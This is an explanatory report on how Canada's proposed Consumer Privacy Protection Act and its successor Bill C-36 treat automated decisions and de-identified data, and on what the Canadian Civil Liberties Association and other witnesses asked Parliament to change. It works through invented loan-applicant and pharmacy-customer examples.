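# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association on automated decision-making in the Consumer Privacy Protection Act

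## What would the Consumer Privacy Protection Act have done about automated decisions?

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) was a proposed Canadian law on how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, but it lapsed in January 2025. Two of its sections dealt with automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make judgments about people, such as who gets a loan. Businesses would have had to disclose in general terms that they used such systems, and explain individual results to anyone affected who asked.

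In a September 2023 brief and in testimony that November, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent rights organisation, argued that the CPPA ranked privacy below commercial interests, and asked for amendments.

### PIPEDA and the attempts to replace it

Canada's existing private-sector privacy law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament adopted in 2000 and which has applied since 2001. It covers organisations that handle personal information in commercial activity, and it also protects employees of federally regulated businesses such as banks and telecommunications companies. Much of its substance is in a schedule of "fair information principles". *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) points out that these principles do not use conventional legislative language. Enforcement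 is weak because the Privacy Commissioner, the independent federal officer who oversees privacy law, can investigate complaints but can make only non-binding recommendations. A complainant who wants more has to go to the Federal Court.

Pressure for a new law built over several years. In the 2018–2019 annual report, the Commissioner called for a rights-based statute and for powers to inspect businesses without grounds for suspicion. In the next year's report, the Commissioner described the existing law as "simply not up to protecting our rights in a digital environment", and in 2020 added proposals on artificial intelligence. A House of Commons committee had also recommended changes, some of them after studying the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The government had a trade reason to act as well. Personal data can move from the European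 Union to Canada without extra safeguards because the European Commission recognised PIPEDA as adequate in 2001, and Charland and colleagues noted in 2022 that a reassessment against the EU's newer and stricter rules was due.

The government described broader aims. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for the bill, wrote in its *Bill C-27 summary* that it wanted to strengthen private-sector privacy law, create rules for the responsible development and use of AI, and carry forward the Digital Charter, ten principles it had published in 2019.

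Bill C-27 was the second attempt to pass a Consumer Privacy Protection Act. The first, Bill C-11, was introduced in the House of Commons on 17 November 2020 and lapsed when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The Library of Parliament described the C-11 version at the time as including a right to an explanation of automated decisions, in sections 62 and 63, the same two sections as in C-27.

The government introduced C-27 on 16 June 2022. It reused most of C-11 and added a law on AI, so that the bill now held three proposed Acts:

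- Part 1 was the CPPA.
- Part 2 was the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act, which would have set up a tribunal to impose penalties and hear appeals under the CPPA.
- Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which placed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems.

A short fourth part dealt only with when the rest would come into force. This report is about Part 1, the privacy law. AIDA was also relevant to automated decisions, but it was a separate statute with its own definitions and duties, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

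C-27 passed second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, in April 2023. According to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), it went to committee on 24 April and was still there when the session ended on 6 January 2025.

On 15 June 2026 the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, Evan Solomon, introduced Bill C-36, which proposes a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA). The law firm Fasken (*Bill C-36*, 2026) counts it as the third attempt at privacy reform in six years. The bill again proposes to replace Part 1 of PIPEDA. It has no counterpart to AIDA, although the law firm Gowling WLG notes that the PPCDA contains provisions on automated decision-making. The bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons on 25 August 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's record (*An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy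 and Consumer Data Act*). On 26 October, the law professor Michael Geist listed privacy reform among the digital bills under debate in the autumn sitting (*The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, 2026).

### What sections 62 and 63 required

PIPEDA has no specific rules on automated decisions, so the CPPA's rules on them would have been new. The provisions below are from the bill as introduced in June 2022.

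The scope of the rules depends first on section 2(1) of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27*, which defines an automated decision system as "any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The techniques it names range from rules-based systems and regression to machine learning and neural networks, and the list is open-ended. The definition is wide mainly because of the word "assists". Software that only informs a human decision still counts, so a business could not have avoided the rules by having an employee sign off on the software's output. The technology can also be as simple as a spreadsheet formula that rejects everyone below a certain income, since that is a rules-based system.

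Section 62 required every organisation to make information about its privacy policies and practices readily available to the public in plain language. Under paragraph 62(2)(c), this information had to include "a general account" of how the organisation used automated decision systems, wherever their results for individuals "could have a significant impact on them". The duty applied whether or not anybody asked, but a business could have written a general account without mentioning any particular person or result.

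Under section 63(3), an organisation that used an automated decision system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone would have had to explain it on request if it could have a significant impact on that person. The organisation would also have had to explain how it obtained the personal information used. This right would have covered predictions that nobody had acted on, as well as results produced from de-identified information, which is personal information altered so that it no longer directly identifies someone.

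What an explanation had to contain was the business of section 63(4), which listed:

- the type of personal information used to make the prediction, recommendation or decision;
- the source of that information;
- the "reasons or principal factors" that led to the result.

The list does not require an organization to describe how the system works in general, rank the factors, or state how much each one counted.

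Both sections rely on the phrase "significant impact", but the bill never defined it. That is a little odd, because section 58, on data breaches, lists what "significant harm" includes, such as financial loss, loss of employment and negative effects on a credit record. That list applies only to section 58. The law firm Blakes also said it was unclear whether "significant impact" in the CPPA would line up with "high-impact system" in AIDA. A refused loan would surely count under any reading. In less obvious cases, the business holding the data would have made the first judgment about whether it owed an explanation, and a person who disagreed would have had to complain.

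Section 63 of C-11 let people ask for an explanation of any automated prediction, recommendation or decision about them, although section 62 limited the public account to systems with "significant impacts". C-27 applied that limit to section 63 as well. An online shop that would have had to explain, on request, why its software expected a customer to like a certain pair of shoes could now have replied that the guess had no significant impact on anyone. Sparing businesses that sort of request makes some sense, but the limit would also have disadvantaged people in less clear-cut cases, who might not be able to show that a result mattered until they knew what it was.

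### An invented example: the refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to an online lender for a $15,000 car loan in a province where the federal Act applies. The lender's scoring model uses her income, outstanding debts and repayment history to give her a score of 540. The lender's cut-off is 600, so it emails her a refusal a few minutes later.

She would not necessarily have known that a model was involved. If the lender relied on her consent, section 15 required it to tell her beforehand, in plain language, why it was collecting her information and how it would use it, but that section did not mention automated systems. Neither section 62 nor section 63 required the lender to mention such a system in its refusal email. She could have looked up the lender's public notice under section 62(2)(c), which might have included a sentence such as "We use automated tools to assess applications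 for credit." She would have learned from it that the lender scored people like her, but not why her own application failed.

She had to request it in writing under section 64. The lender had to help her prepare the request if she said she needed help, and could charge her only a minimal fee, which it had to tell her about in advance. If the request arrived on 5 March, the lender had until 4 April to answer. It could take up to 30 more days if meeting that deadline would unreasonably interfere with its activities or leave too little time for necessary consultations, but it had to write to her with its reasons by 4 April. If the lender didn't answer by the deadline, that counted as a refusal.

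A short answer might have been enough. The lender could have written that it used her income, which it took from her application form, and her debts and repayment history, which it got from a credit bureau. It could have added that the principal factors were a high level of debt for her income and a missed payment last autumn. It would have had to say this in plain language. Section 63(4) did not require it to disclose the cut-off of 600, the weight of the missed payment in the score, or what change in her finances would have produced a different result.

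Now suppose that she never missed a payment, and that the credit bureau mixed up her file with somebody else's. The explanation alone might not have shown this, because section 63(4) required only the *type* of information used. To see the actual entry, she needed the older right of access to her personal information in section 63(1), and she could have requested both in the same letter. Once she had access and could demonstrate the error, section 71 required the lender to correct its record and, where appropriate, to pass the correction on to third parties that had access to the information. If the lender disagreed with her, it had to record the disagreement. But section 71 did not require the lender to run the corrected file through the model again.

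Section 70(7) also allowed the lender to refuse access to personal information if giving it would reveal confidential commercial information, although the lender had to hand over whatever it could separate from the confidential part. A lender might well have used this clause to protect its scoring model. It is less clear whether the clause would have helped, since it covers access to personal information and does not mention the explanation that section 63(3) required.

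If the lender refused or ignored her request, she had six months to complain to the Privacy Commissioner. The Commissioner could investigate, hold an inquiry and, unlike under PIPEDA, order the lender to comply. The bill allowed a year from the complaint for completing an inquiry, and the Commissioner could extend that by up to another year. Section 94 listed the provisions whose breach could lead the Commissioner to recommend a fine to the new tribunal, up to the higher of $10 million and 3% of the organisation's gross global revenue. Section 63 was not on the list, so a lender that refused to explain a particular decision risked, in the first instance, an order to explain it rather than the fine it would have risked for breaching the general duty of openness in section 62(1) by publishing nothing about its practices.

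Even if the applicant had won every point on section 63, she would have received an explanation but no loan. Neither section would have let her opt out of the scoring model, before or after the refusal, or insist that a person look at her application. Charland and colleagues observe that the CPPA gave no explicit right to make submissions to an employee of the organisation to have an automated decision reversed. In an exchange with witnesses reproduced on openparliament.ca, one member of Parliament contrasted C-27 with Quebec's recent privacy reform and asked what it would mean for consumers that the federal bill had no provision for opposing the use of an automated system or having its decision reviewed. Once the applicant had the explanation and the error in her file had been corrected, she could have asked the lender to reconsider, but the lender could have declined.

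## What did CCLA say about automated decisions and the right to an explanation?

In its brief of 12 September 2023, CCLA did not ask Parliament to change section 62 or section 63. Only nine of the brief's 23 recommendations concern the CPPA. They cover privacy as a right, the definitions of personal and sensitive information, the purposes for which businesses may use data, exceptions to consent, and de-identified data. Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) wrote in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* that their submission "speaks briefly" to the CPPA before an extended discussion of AIDA. They mention section 62 once, in a passage about how long businesses keep sensitive information.

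CCLA gave its views on notice, opting out and explanations in the part of the brief about AIDA. Quoting them as criticism of the CPPA misapplies them to a different proposed law.

### What CCLA asked for under AIDA

Section 11 of AIDA would have required anyone who managed a high-impact AI system, or made one available for use, to publish a plain-language description of it on a website. The description had to cover the system's intended use, the content it generated, the decisions, recommendations or predictions it made, and any measures to reduce harm. Konikoff and colleagues called this a good start but objected that it excluded every system not classed as high-impact, a category AIDA left to regulations that the government had not yet drafted.

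CCLA argued that people have a right to know when an AI system is using their personal information. This would mean "meaningful notice of the use of algorithmic technologies" and "the capacity to opt out of their use in decisions". CCLA gave the examples of a patient whose records go into a diagnostic system and an artist whose work helps to generate AI art, both of whom should be told. Neither example shows how opting out would work, and none of the brief's 23 recommendations mentions it. CCLA supported notice a little more fully, since the petition attached to the brief calls for rules requiring businesses and public bodies to tell people when and how they use AI.

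CCLA's formal request, Recommendation 19, would have amended section 11 to put transparency obligations on all AI systems. CCLA suggested modelling them on the duties for lower-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. These obligations "can include" an explanation of how a system arrived at its decisions and information on its training data and accuracy.

"Can include" is weak wording for a demand, and it is unclear who would have received the explanation. Section 11 was about a public web page, so amending it would most naturally have produced a general description for anyone to read, whereas section 63(3) of the CPPA required an explanation of one result for the person it concerned. The woman in the earlier example, whom an online lender refused a car loan, might have learned from a notice under Recommendation 19 that the lender trained its model on ten years of past loans,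 and how often the model wrongly predicted that someone would default. She would not have learned that a missed payment had counted against her. But the notice could have given regulators and journalists useful information about training data and accuracy, which section 63(4) did not require the lender to disclose.

CCLA wanted all this because, Konikoff and colleagues wrote, people cannot sue or complain about a process if they do not understand it or do not know that anyone is using it. They added that disclosure would not solve every problem, because even experts find AI hard to understand.

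That argument applies at least as strongly to the CPPA. Section 63(3) gave the loan applicant an explanation only if she asked for one, and the lender's email did not have to mention the model, so she might have had no reason to ask. A short amendment could have required the lender to disclose it, and it is a little surprising that CCLA did not propose one.

Daniel Konikoff, then interim director of CCLA's privacy, technology and surveillance programme, testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 2 November 2023. His five-minute opening statement highlighted three amendments but did not mention section 62 or 63 (*Evidence, Number 094*, 2023). He came closest to addressing them when he asked for the bill to recognise "our equality rights in the face of data discrimination and algorithmic bias". He said those risks grow as more data goes into AI systems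 that make important predictions and decisions. This is a complaint about unequal treatment, and an explanation helps with that only if it gives someone evidence of it. He listed AIDA's lack of transparency requirements among the problems he did not have time to discuss.

Konikoff also said AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if Parliament did not scrap it, reset it or separate it from the bill. Asked about timing, he said the call to start over applied to AIDA, not the CPPA. This put CCLA in an awkward position on explanations, because dropping AIDA would also have removed Recommendation 19, and CCLA's remaining amendments would have left the CPPA's rules on automated decisions as the government wrote them.

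### A separate brief on section 63(3)

The direct criticism of section 63(3) comes from *Submissions on Bill C-27*, a joint brief by Jane Bailey, Jacquelyn Burkell and Brenda McPhail. Bailey is a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and Burkell is a professor of information and media studies at Western University. McPhail was on leave as director of CCLA's privacy project and was running a master's programme at McMaster University. All three signed with their university positions. They list CCLA among several organisations whose concerns they share, and a footnote says that some of their points about privacy as a human right come from unpublished work McPhail did at CCLA. Their thinking clearly overlaps with CCLA's, but the joint brief is not a CCLA submission, and CCLA's own brief does not include the joint brief's proposal on section 63(3).

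In the joint brief's single paragraph on automated decisions, Bailey and colleagues object that section 63(3) left "significant" undefined and gave people no recourse beyond the explanation. They contrast the section with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They propose letting people ask a human decision-maker to reconsider, which they say would go "some way" toward closing the gap.

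The comparison with Europe is fair on recourse, but Article 22 is narrower than section 63(3) because it covers only decisions that software makes alone, while the CPPA also covered software that assisted a person. Article 22 also has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, and an online loan could easily fall under one of them. In those cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. For a loan applicant, the main advantage of the European rule is therefore often human review, which Bailey and colleagues wanted to add to the CPPA.

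Review would have helped the loan applicant if the credit bureau had mixed up her file with someone else's. Under the CPPA, the lender could have corrected its record and left the refusal in place, but a right to reconsideration would have required an employee to look at the corrected file. Review would have helped her less if the file had been accurate and the employee had been told to follow the score. The joint brief does not specify how thorough the reconsideration must be or how soon it must happen.

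CCLA's opt-out would have helped her less. She could have asked at the start for a person to assess her application, but that person would probably have read the same credit bureau file, with the same mistake.

### Harms to groups

Much of the joint brief is about a problem that reconsidering one person's case would not solve. Bailey and colleagues describe five ways in which asking individuals for consent fails to protect privacy and equality. Two of them affect the person who consents, who cannot foresee how businesses will use her data later and may not realise what else it reveals about her. Stronger consent rules could deal with those, they think. In the other three, the effects reach people who were never asked:

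- someone who appears in another person's data, such as a friend in a photo;
- a group that shares a characteristic long used to discriminate, such as race or gender;
- a group that exists only because an algorithm has sorted people with similar profiles together.

A model can also disadvantage groups that human rights statutes don't list. For example, a lender's model might find that people who apply after midnight and have recently changed their phone number repay less often. These people have no history of being discriminated against as a group, but the lender could now refuse most of them. Each person refused could ask for an explanation under section 63(3) and get an accurate one without learning how many others the lender had refused for the same reason, or whether most of those people were shift workers.

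Bailey and colleagues give a similar, real example in the joint brief. They cite a 2013 study in which Latanya Sweeney found that Google's AdSense was 25% more likely to show an ad suggesting a criminal record after a search for a Black-identifying name than after a search for a white-identifying one. Nobody could have discovered this difference from the results of one search, no matter how well Google explained them.

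In a related argument, CCLA objected that AIDA defined harm only as harm to individuals. Konikoff and colleagues said this could make group harms unduly difficult to demonstrate. In Recommendation 13, they asked Parliament to add harm to groups and to count biased output as a harm in itself. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, supported the point when he and Konikoff appeared at the same hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. He said that harm to an individual can be hard to prove and may become evident only across a whole population.

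This is only a partial objection to section 63. A right to an explanation can serve one person well while other laws deal with discrimination. Bailey and colleagues seem to accept some of this. They acknowledge that sections 62 and 63(3) put some limits on algorithmic decision-making, and many of their remedies for groups lie outside the CPPA, such as legal limits on the use of AI systems and audits for privacy and equity. Oddly, they also list human reconsideration under group and community rights, although reviewing one woman's loan does little for anybody else. They are more convincing when they point out that the CPPA would have governed the data used to train and run AI systems, so gaps in it would have carried over into whatever AIDA regulated.

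### Should businesses have had to explain more, or less?

The Privacy Commissioner did ask for a change to section 63. Recommendation 8 of the Commissioner's submission on C-27 would have required organisations to explain, on request, all predictions, recommendations, decisions and profiling done with automated decision systems. This would have removed the significant-impact threshold and the argument over what "significant" means. It would also have allowed requests that the threshold excluded, such as asking why a shop recommended a pair of shoes. A shop could probably answer most of those with a standard paragraph, so they might not have added much work.

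In testimony on 30 November 2023, published on openparliament.ca, a consumer advocate described people whose credit card applications are rejected without explanation and who have no way of knowing that the decision may have been automated. The witness recommended that businesses tell people when a decision about them was automated and explain the decision. As a further step, the witness suggested that a human could review it, "somewhat as is possible in Quebec". The witness also mentioned media reports of people who were denied credit because of errors in their information.

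Quebec's privacy reform, Law 25, already provides for all of this. A business that bases a decision exclusively on automated processing has to say so by the time it informs the person of the decision. The person can ask for the reasons and principal factors behind the decision, and can present observations to an employee who can review it. In the example, the lender would have had to state in its email that software made the decision, which would have met CCLA's demand for notice where it mattered most. Quebec's rule does not include a general right to opt out beforehand. Like Article 22, it is also narrower than section 63(3) because it covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing.

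The Canadian Bankers Association and the technology lawyer Barry Sookman argued for a narrower duty to explain. An obvious way to narrow section 63 would have been to drop "assists" from the definition of an automated decision system, so that the duty applied only when software decided alone. There is a reasonable case for that, because a bank may use software to sort applications, flag oddities and estimate risk before an employee decides, and the CPPA could have required the bank to explain outputs that the employee gave little weight or ignored. A narrower rule would also have been closer to those in Quebec and the EU, which would suit businesses that operate in several places.

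Under the narrower rule, the lender would still have owed the refused applicant an explanation, because its software turned her down without any human involvement. But if a clerk had checked her score of 540 against the cut-off of 600 and clicked "decline", the lender could have said that a person made the decision and that it owed her no explanation, even though the score determined the outcome. This is a good reason to keep the word "assists".

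The lender has a better argument when an employee has read the applicant's payslips, called her employer and treated the score as one item among several. Explaining the score might then tell her little about why she was refused. But section 63(4) required very little, and a lender that cannot state the principal factors behind a score probably should not rely on it.

Cost is a stronger objection to human involvement than to explanations. An online lender that refuses thousands of people a month would need staff with the authority and time to reconsider applications. An opt-out could cost even more, because every applicant could use it before knowing the result, while only people with an unfavourable result have much reason to ask for a review.

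### Automated decisions in Bill C-36

The PPCDA keeps much of what C-27 proposed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that both bills deal with disclosing the use of automated systems. Bill C-36 still defines an automated decision system to include technology that "assists" human judgment. It keeps the public account in section 62(2)(c) and does not change the required contents of an explanation, the written request or the 30-day limit for answering.

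The most important addition is section 63(6), which requires an organisation to let people make written representations to an employee "who is able to review" the prediction, recommendation or decision. This is very close to Quebec's rule and provides much of the reconsideration that Bailey and colleagues proposed. The applicant with the mixed-up credit file could now write to someone with the power to change the result. However, section 63(6) does not expressly require the employee to carry out a review or give reasons. The 30-day limit applies to "a request made under section 63", and it is unclear whether written representations count as one.

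The threshold has changed too. Both sections now apply to results that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person, which is nearly the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR. Section 2 does not define the phrase. Canadian courts could draw on European material, though they would not have to follow it, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The new wording may also exclude some results that "significant impact" would have covered. According to DLA Piper, the government's backgrounder lists "inappropriate surveillance pricing", where a business sets prices using people's personal data, as an unfair practice that the PPCDA should address. A shopper who paid four dollars more than her neighbour might struggle to show that this was comparable to a legal effect, and might therefore have no right to an explanation of the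 price.

Bill C-36 also changes the definition of personal information to expressly include information "that is inferred about the individual". A credit score is an inference, so the applicant would have a good argument for seeing the score of 540 under the ordinary right of access, unless an exception applied.

These sections include neither of CCLA's practical demands from 2023. The lender would still not have to mention its model in the refusal email, and the applicant could not opt out of being assessed by the model.

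The day after the government introduced the bill, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association listed "a transparency measure for algorithmic decision-making" among its improvements to existing law. It added that broad exceptions for business activities, permissive rules on de-identified data and a weaker role for the Privacy Commissioner undermined these improvements. Tamir Israel, the director of CCLA's privacy programme, said the bill put "scant constraints on AI". The statement is short, cites no section numbers and does not mention the new opportunity to make representations. CCLA does not seem to have followed it with a detailed brief like its 2023 brief.

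How far the exceptions weaken the right to an explanation depends on which ones CCLA had in mind. The exceptions for business activities let an organisation use personal information without consent, but the right to an explanation in section 63(4) applies whether or not the person consented. The exception for de-identified data is a more serious problem. Under section 63(2) of Bill C-36, an organisation does not have to act on "a request in respect of de-identified personal information". This exception comes directly after the right of access and may apply only to it, but the wording does not say so. A lender that removed names from applications before scoring them could try to use the exception to refuse an explanation. Its argument would be weaker because it would have to match the score to the applicant again before sending her a refusal. Under C-27 it could not have made this argument,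 because the right to an explanation covered results produced from de-identified information.

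## Why did CCLA object to the rules on sensitive and de-identified data?

CCLA objected because the CPPA gave extra protection to "sensitive" information without defining the term, and because it let the government add exceptions to the rules on de-identified information by regulation. CCLA misread the de-identification section it wanted to amend, but its worry about regulations still applies to what that section did.

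### One customer record in three forms

PIPEDA defines neither de-identified nor anonymized information, as Blakes noted in *Third Time's the Charm*. The CPPA defined de-identified information as personal information that an organisation had modified so that an individual "cannot be directly identified from it", although a risk of identification remained. It defined anonymizing as modifying information "irreversibly and permanently", following generally accepted best practices, so that nobody could identify an individual from it "directly or indirectly, by any means".

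The table uses an invented pharmacy customer, Ruth Adeyemi, to illustrate each category. Its last column is based on *Expanding the scope of privacy legislation under the Consumer Privacy Protection Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Category | What the pharmacy holds | How much of the CPPA applied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Ruth Adeyemi, her email address, female, born 14 March 1961, her postal code, bought glucose test strips on 3 May | All of it |
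| De-identified | Customer 7731, female, born 14 March 1961, the same postal code, bought glucose test strips on 3 May | Some of it |
| Anonymized | Women in their sixties in eastern Ontario bought 2,140 packs of test strips in May | None of it |

Someone could still identify Ruth from the de-identified version. Suppose her postal code covers a village of 700 people, about 350 of them women. Their birth dates are spread over roughly 80 years, or 29,000 days, so the chance that another woman in the village was born on the same day as Ruth is a little over 1%. Anyone with a leaked gym membership list that gives names, birth dates and postal codes could match customer 7731 to Ruth and infer that she may have diabetes. Her birth date, sex and postal code are indirect identifiers, meaning that they single her out in combination even though none of them names her.

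C-27 would still have classed customer 7731's record as de-identified, because it identifies nobody directly. C-11, the 2020 bill, had a stricter test, based on whether anyone could use the information to identify a person "in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, alone or in combination with other information". A leaked membership list is fairly easy to foresee, so under C-11 the pharmacy would probably have had to make the birth date and postal code less precise as well.

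### Which rules stopped applying

Section 2(3) of the House of Commons of Canada's text treated de-identified information as personal information, but it excluded a list of provisions from that rule:

- sections 20, 21, 22(1) and 39(1), which let organisations act without consent to de-identify information, to use de-identified information for internal research, analysis and development, to assess a possible business transaction, or to disclose it for "socially beneficial" purposes;
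- sections 55, 56, 63(1), 71 and 72, on deletion at a person's request, accuracy, access, correction and moving data to another organisation;
- sections 74, 75 and 116, on de-identification itself and the Commissioner's power to authorise exceptions.

For a customer, losing the rights to access and delete data mattered most. Ruth could have asked the pharmacy to delete her account, but on the natural reading of section 2(3) she could not have made it delete the de-identified record of customer 7731. A good reason for this limit is that the pharmacy would have had to work out which record was hers, which de-identification was meant to avoid. The pharmacy would still have had other duties, including maintaining security safeguards and, under section 53, not keeping the information longer than necessary.

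The right to an explanation of an automated decision also remained, because the list includes section 63(1), on access, but not section 63(3). A refused loan applicant could have used section 63(1) to see only what the lender still held under her name, not her de-identified entry. A lender that scored applications without names might also have breached section 75, since matching a score back to an applicant in order to refuse her looks like the re-identification that section prohibited.

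### Recommendation 9 and what section 75 really did

Section 74 required an organisation that de-identified information to use technical and administrative measures in proportion to its purpose and to the sensitivity of the information. Charland and colleagues observe that the bill did not define those measures. Section 75 then prohibited organisations from using de-identified information, alone or with other information, to identify an individual. It made exceptions for:

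- (a) testing security safeguards;
- (b) complying with the CPPA or with other federal or provincial law;
- (c) testing the fairness and accuracy of models and systems developed with de-identified information;
- (d) testing how well the de-identification worked;
- (e) purposes or situations that the Commissioner authorised under section 116;
- (f) "any other prescribed circumstance".

Breaking the prohibition was an offence, with a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of the organisation's gross global revenue, whichever was higher.

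In Recommendation 9, Konikoff and colleagues asked Parliament to strike the words of paragraph (f). They said the section listed "conditions under which businesses are permitted to use de-identified information" and called the final words overbroad. They argued that the bill did not say what a prescribed circumstance was, and that no regulations yet existed to define it. Even if there had been regulations, they argued, the government could change them too easily.

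This reverses the meaning of section 75, which banned re-identifying people. Paragraph (f) let the government add exceptions to that ban. Bailey and colleagues correctly describe the section in the joint brief as a limit on using de-identified information to re-identify an individual, and Charland and colleagues read it the same way. The permissions to use de-identified data without consent were mainly in sections 21, 22 and 39. Recommendation 9 would have left all three unchanged, so the pharmacy could have kept analysing customer 7731's purchases.

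The amendment would still have closed the list at five exceptions, because the words CCLA wanted to remove are the whole of paragraph (f). Cabinet could not then have made a regulation allowing the pharmacy to re-identify customer 7731 as Ruth for some new reason, such as sending her advertisements for insulin pumps. Parliament would have had to amend the Act, or the Commissioner would have had to authorise it. That is arguably a bigger gain than the one CCLA thought it was asking for, because naming Ruth intrudes on her more than counting her purchases does.

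The government would have lost some flexibility. If a manufacturer discovered that its test strips gave false readings, for example, the pharmacy would have a good reason to find out who bought them. But paragraph (b) would cover a recall that the law required, and the Commissioner could have dealt with other recalls under paragraph (e), so the loss seems small.

### The joint brief's wider demands

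Protection had weakened most since C-11 in the definition of "de-identify", but CCLA's brief did not ask to change it. Bailey and colleagues welcomed C-27 for bringing de-identified information expressly within the law, but objected that the new definition required only the removal of direct identifiers. They wanted C-11's definition back and de-identified data to count as personal information throughout the Act.

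CCLA also wanted to delete section 6(5), which exempted anonymized information from the CPPA. It argued that true anonymization is notoriously difficult, and that the Commissioner should be able to audit it and help set the standard. That standard would need updating as technology changed. Even perfect anonymization would not have satisfied CCLA, because it does not prevent harm to groups. For example, an insurer that bought the pharmacy's figures could raise prices for older women in eastern Ontario without knowing who any of them were.

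Section 39 allowed an organisation to disclose de-identified information without the person's knowledge or consent for a purpose related to health, public amenities or infrastructure, or the environment. The recipients could be government institutions, hospitals, universities, public libraries, or bodies with a legal or contractual mandate to carry out such a purpose. On 26 October 2023, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the government had copied section 39 word for word from C-11, where "de-identified" meant something close to what C-27 called anonymized (*Evidence, Number 092*, 2023). As a result, the section covered riskier data in C-27 than it had in C-11.

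Scassa thought such disclosures were a useful idea but needed safeguards. She proposed written notice to the Commissioner, a data-sharing agreement and, ideally, a public notice. Bailey and colleagues went further, wanting the Commissioner to review each disclosure beforehand, with power to refuse it, and to publish its purpose and recipients. They also wanted individuals to be able to opt out. The opt-out is the most debatable of these proposals, since a health study loses some of its value if the people who opt out differ from those who stay in. Prior review and publication would avoid this problem but take up the Commissioner's time.

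CCLA's objection to regulations would have applied better to section 39 than to section 75, because section 39 would have let cabinet directly widen the use of de-identified data by adding new recipients and new "socially beneficial" purposes by regulation. None of CCLA's recommendations mentions section 39.

### Were the standards too weak or too strict?

Brenda McPhail, who co-wrote the joint brief, presented it at the same hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. She said someone could identify her from her postal code, her gender and a few other facts, so the definition of de-identified information should cover indirect identifiers. She also objected that the bill treated anonymization as equivalent to deletion. The CPPA defined "dispose" as permanently deleting personal information or anonymizing it, so if Ruth had asked a pharmacy to delete her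 information, it could have anonymized the information and kept using it. McPhail therefore called the right to deletion "moderately illusory." She said that if the law was going to accept anonymization as a substitute, somebody had to be certain that it had worked.

Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member of the committee, told McPhail that other witnesses had suggested at the previous meeting that the bill set the bar too high. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, one witness said that in practice "you're never going to reach the standard" in the definition of anonymization, and asked why it was in the Act at all. The witness supported a test of whether it was reasonable to expect, in the circumstances, that someone could identify an individual from the data. The witness also noted that section 21 confined de-identified data to internal use. Two pharmacy chains, for example, could not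 have relied on that section to pool their de-identified records and study a drug's side effects.

McPhail largely agreed that perfect anonymization is extremely hard to achieve. She mentioned data brokers who advertise thousands of data points on enormous numbers of people, which others could combine with supposedly anonymous records. The disagreement was over what to do about it. If nobody can meet the standard, businesses have little reason to try, because their data will stay under the law however much work they do. But a lower standard exempts more data from the law while some risk to individuals remains.

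Michael Geist, testifying alongside McPhail, offered a reasonable compromise. He understood the pressure to match other statutes, but wanted the Commissioner to be able to audit or review anonymized data, "particularly if a lower standard is adopted". The joint brief's claim that section 6(5) left no oversight is slightly too strong, since data that did not meet the definition of anonymized would have remained personal information, and the Commissioner could have investigated it. But an audit under section 97 required reasonable grounds to believe that an organisation had broken the law or was likely to. Ruth could hardly supply those grounds, because she would not know what the pharmacy had done with her record.

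### Naming personal and sensitive information

CCLA's other two recommendations on data were about definitions. The CPPA defined personal information as "information about an identifiable individual", as PIPEDA does. Recommendation 2 would have added examples from the GDPR, including names, ID numbers, location data, online identifiers and factors specific to a person's physical, genetic, economic or social identity. The general definition probably already covers these, so the examples would mainly have made the law more certain, especially about online identifiers such as the number an advertiser assigns to a phone. The GDPR also says a person may be identifiable "directly or indirectly". CCLA did not ask for that wording, which would have helped more than the examples with a record like customer 7731's.

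Recommendation 3 had more practical importance. Under the CPPA, the sensitivity of information affected whether a business could rely on implied consent, how long it could keep the information and how well it had to protect it. The bill identified only minors' information as sensitive. Konikoff and colleagues wanted a subcategory that included health, financial, genetic and biometric data, ethnic and racial origins, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. They argued that without a definition, businesses might not take such information seriously enough and might protect it poorly. A definition would also have strengthened section 74, because a pharmacy could not have claimed that purchases of test strips needed only light de-identification.

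Konikoff and colleagues maintained that some categories of information always carry particular risks, though they accepted that sensitivity often depends on context. A postal code, for example, is usually harmless, but not when it reveals the address of a women's shelter. A business might also treat everything missing from a list of sensitive categories as ordinary. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, told the committee that the bill should define sensitive information and add a non-exhaustive list of categories, which would name specific categories while leaving room for context.

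Biometric data, such as measurements of a face or fingerprint, are a good candidate for such a list. People cannot change their face as they would a stolen password, and a camera can record it without their noticing. In the part of their brief on AIDA, Konikoff and colleagues cited Cadillac Fairview, a shopping-centre company that collected 5 million photos of shoppers without consent and used facial recognition to analyse their age and gender. They also cited Clearview AI, which unlawfully took 3 billion facial images from social networking sites. Bailey and colleagues added the case of a First Nations man whom a Canadian Tire store flagged as a shoplifter because of an inaccurate facial recognition match. British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that the retailer's use of the technology broke provincial law.

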